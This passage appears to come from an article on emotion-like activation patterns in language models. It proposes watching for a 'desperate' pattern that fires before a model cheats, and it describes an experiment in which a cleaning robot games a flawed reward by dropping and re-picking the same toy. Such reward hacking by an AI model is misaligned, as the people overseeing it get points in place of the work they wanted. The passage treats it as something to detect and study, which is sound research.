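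Emotion patterns in language models could also make the models easier to supervise, whether or not a model needs those patterns to do its job. If a pattern such as "desperate" becomes active before a model cheats, developers could watch for it and intervene. Luo Lab suggests something similar, a kind of psychiatric monitoring for models.

Researchers could test whether an emotion-like signal improves an agent's alignment or only speeds up its learning by giving agents a deliberately flawed goal. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each toy it picks up, so it can score without limit by repeatedly dropping and picking up the same toy. If a robot with the signal tidied the room and stopped while an ordinary robot kept dropping the toy, the signal would have improved its alignment. If the robot with the signal merely discovered the trick sooner, the signal would only have helped it learn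 faster.
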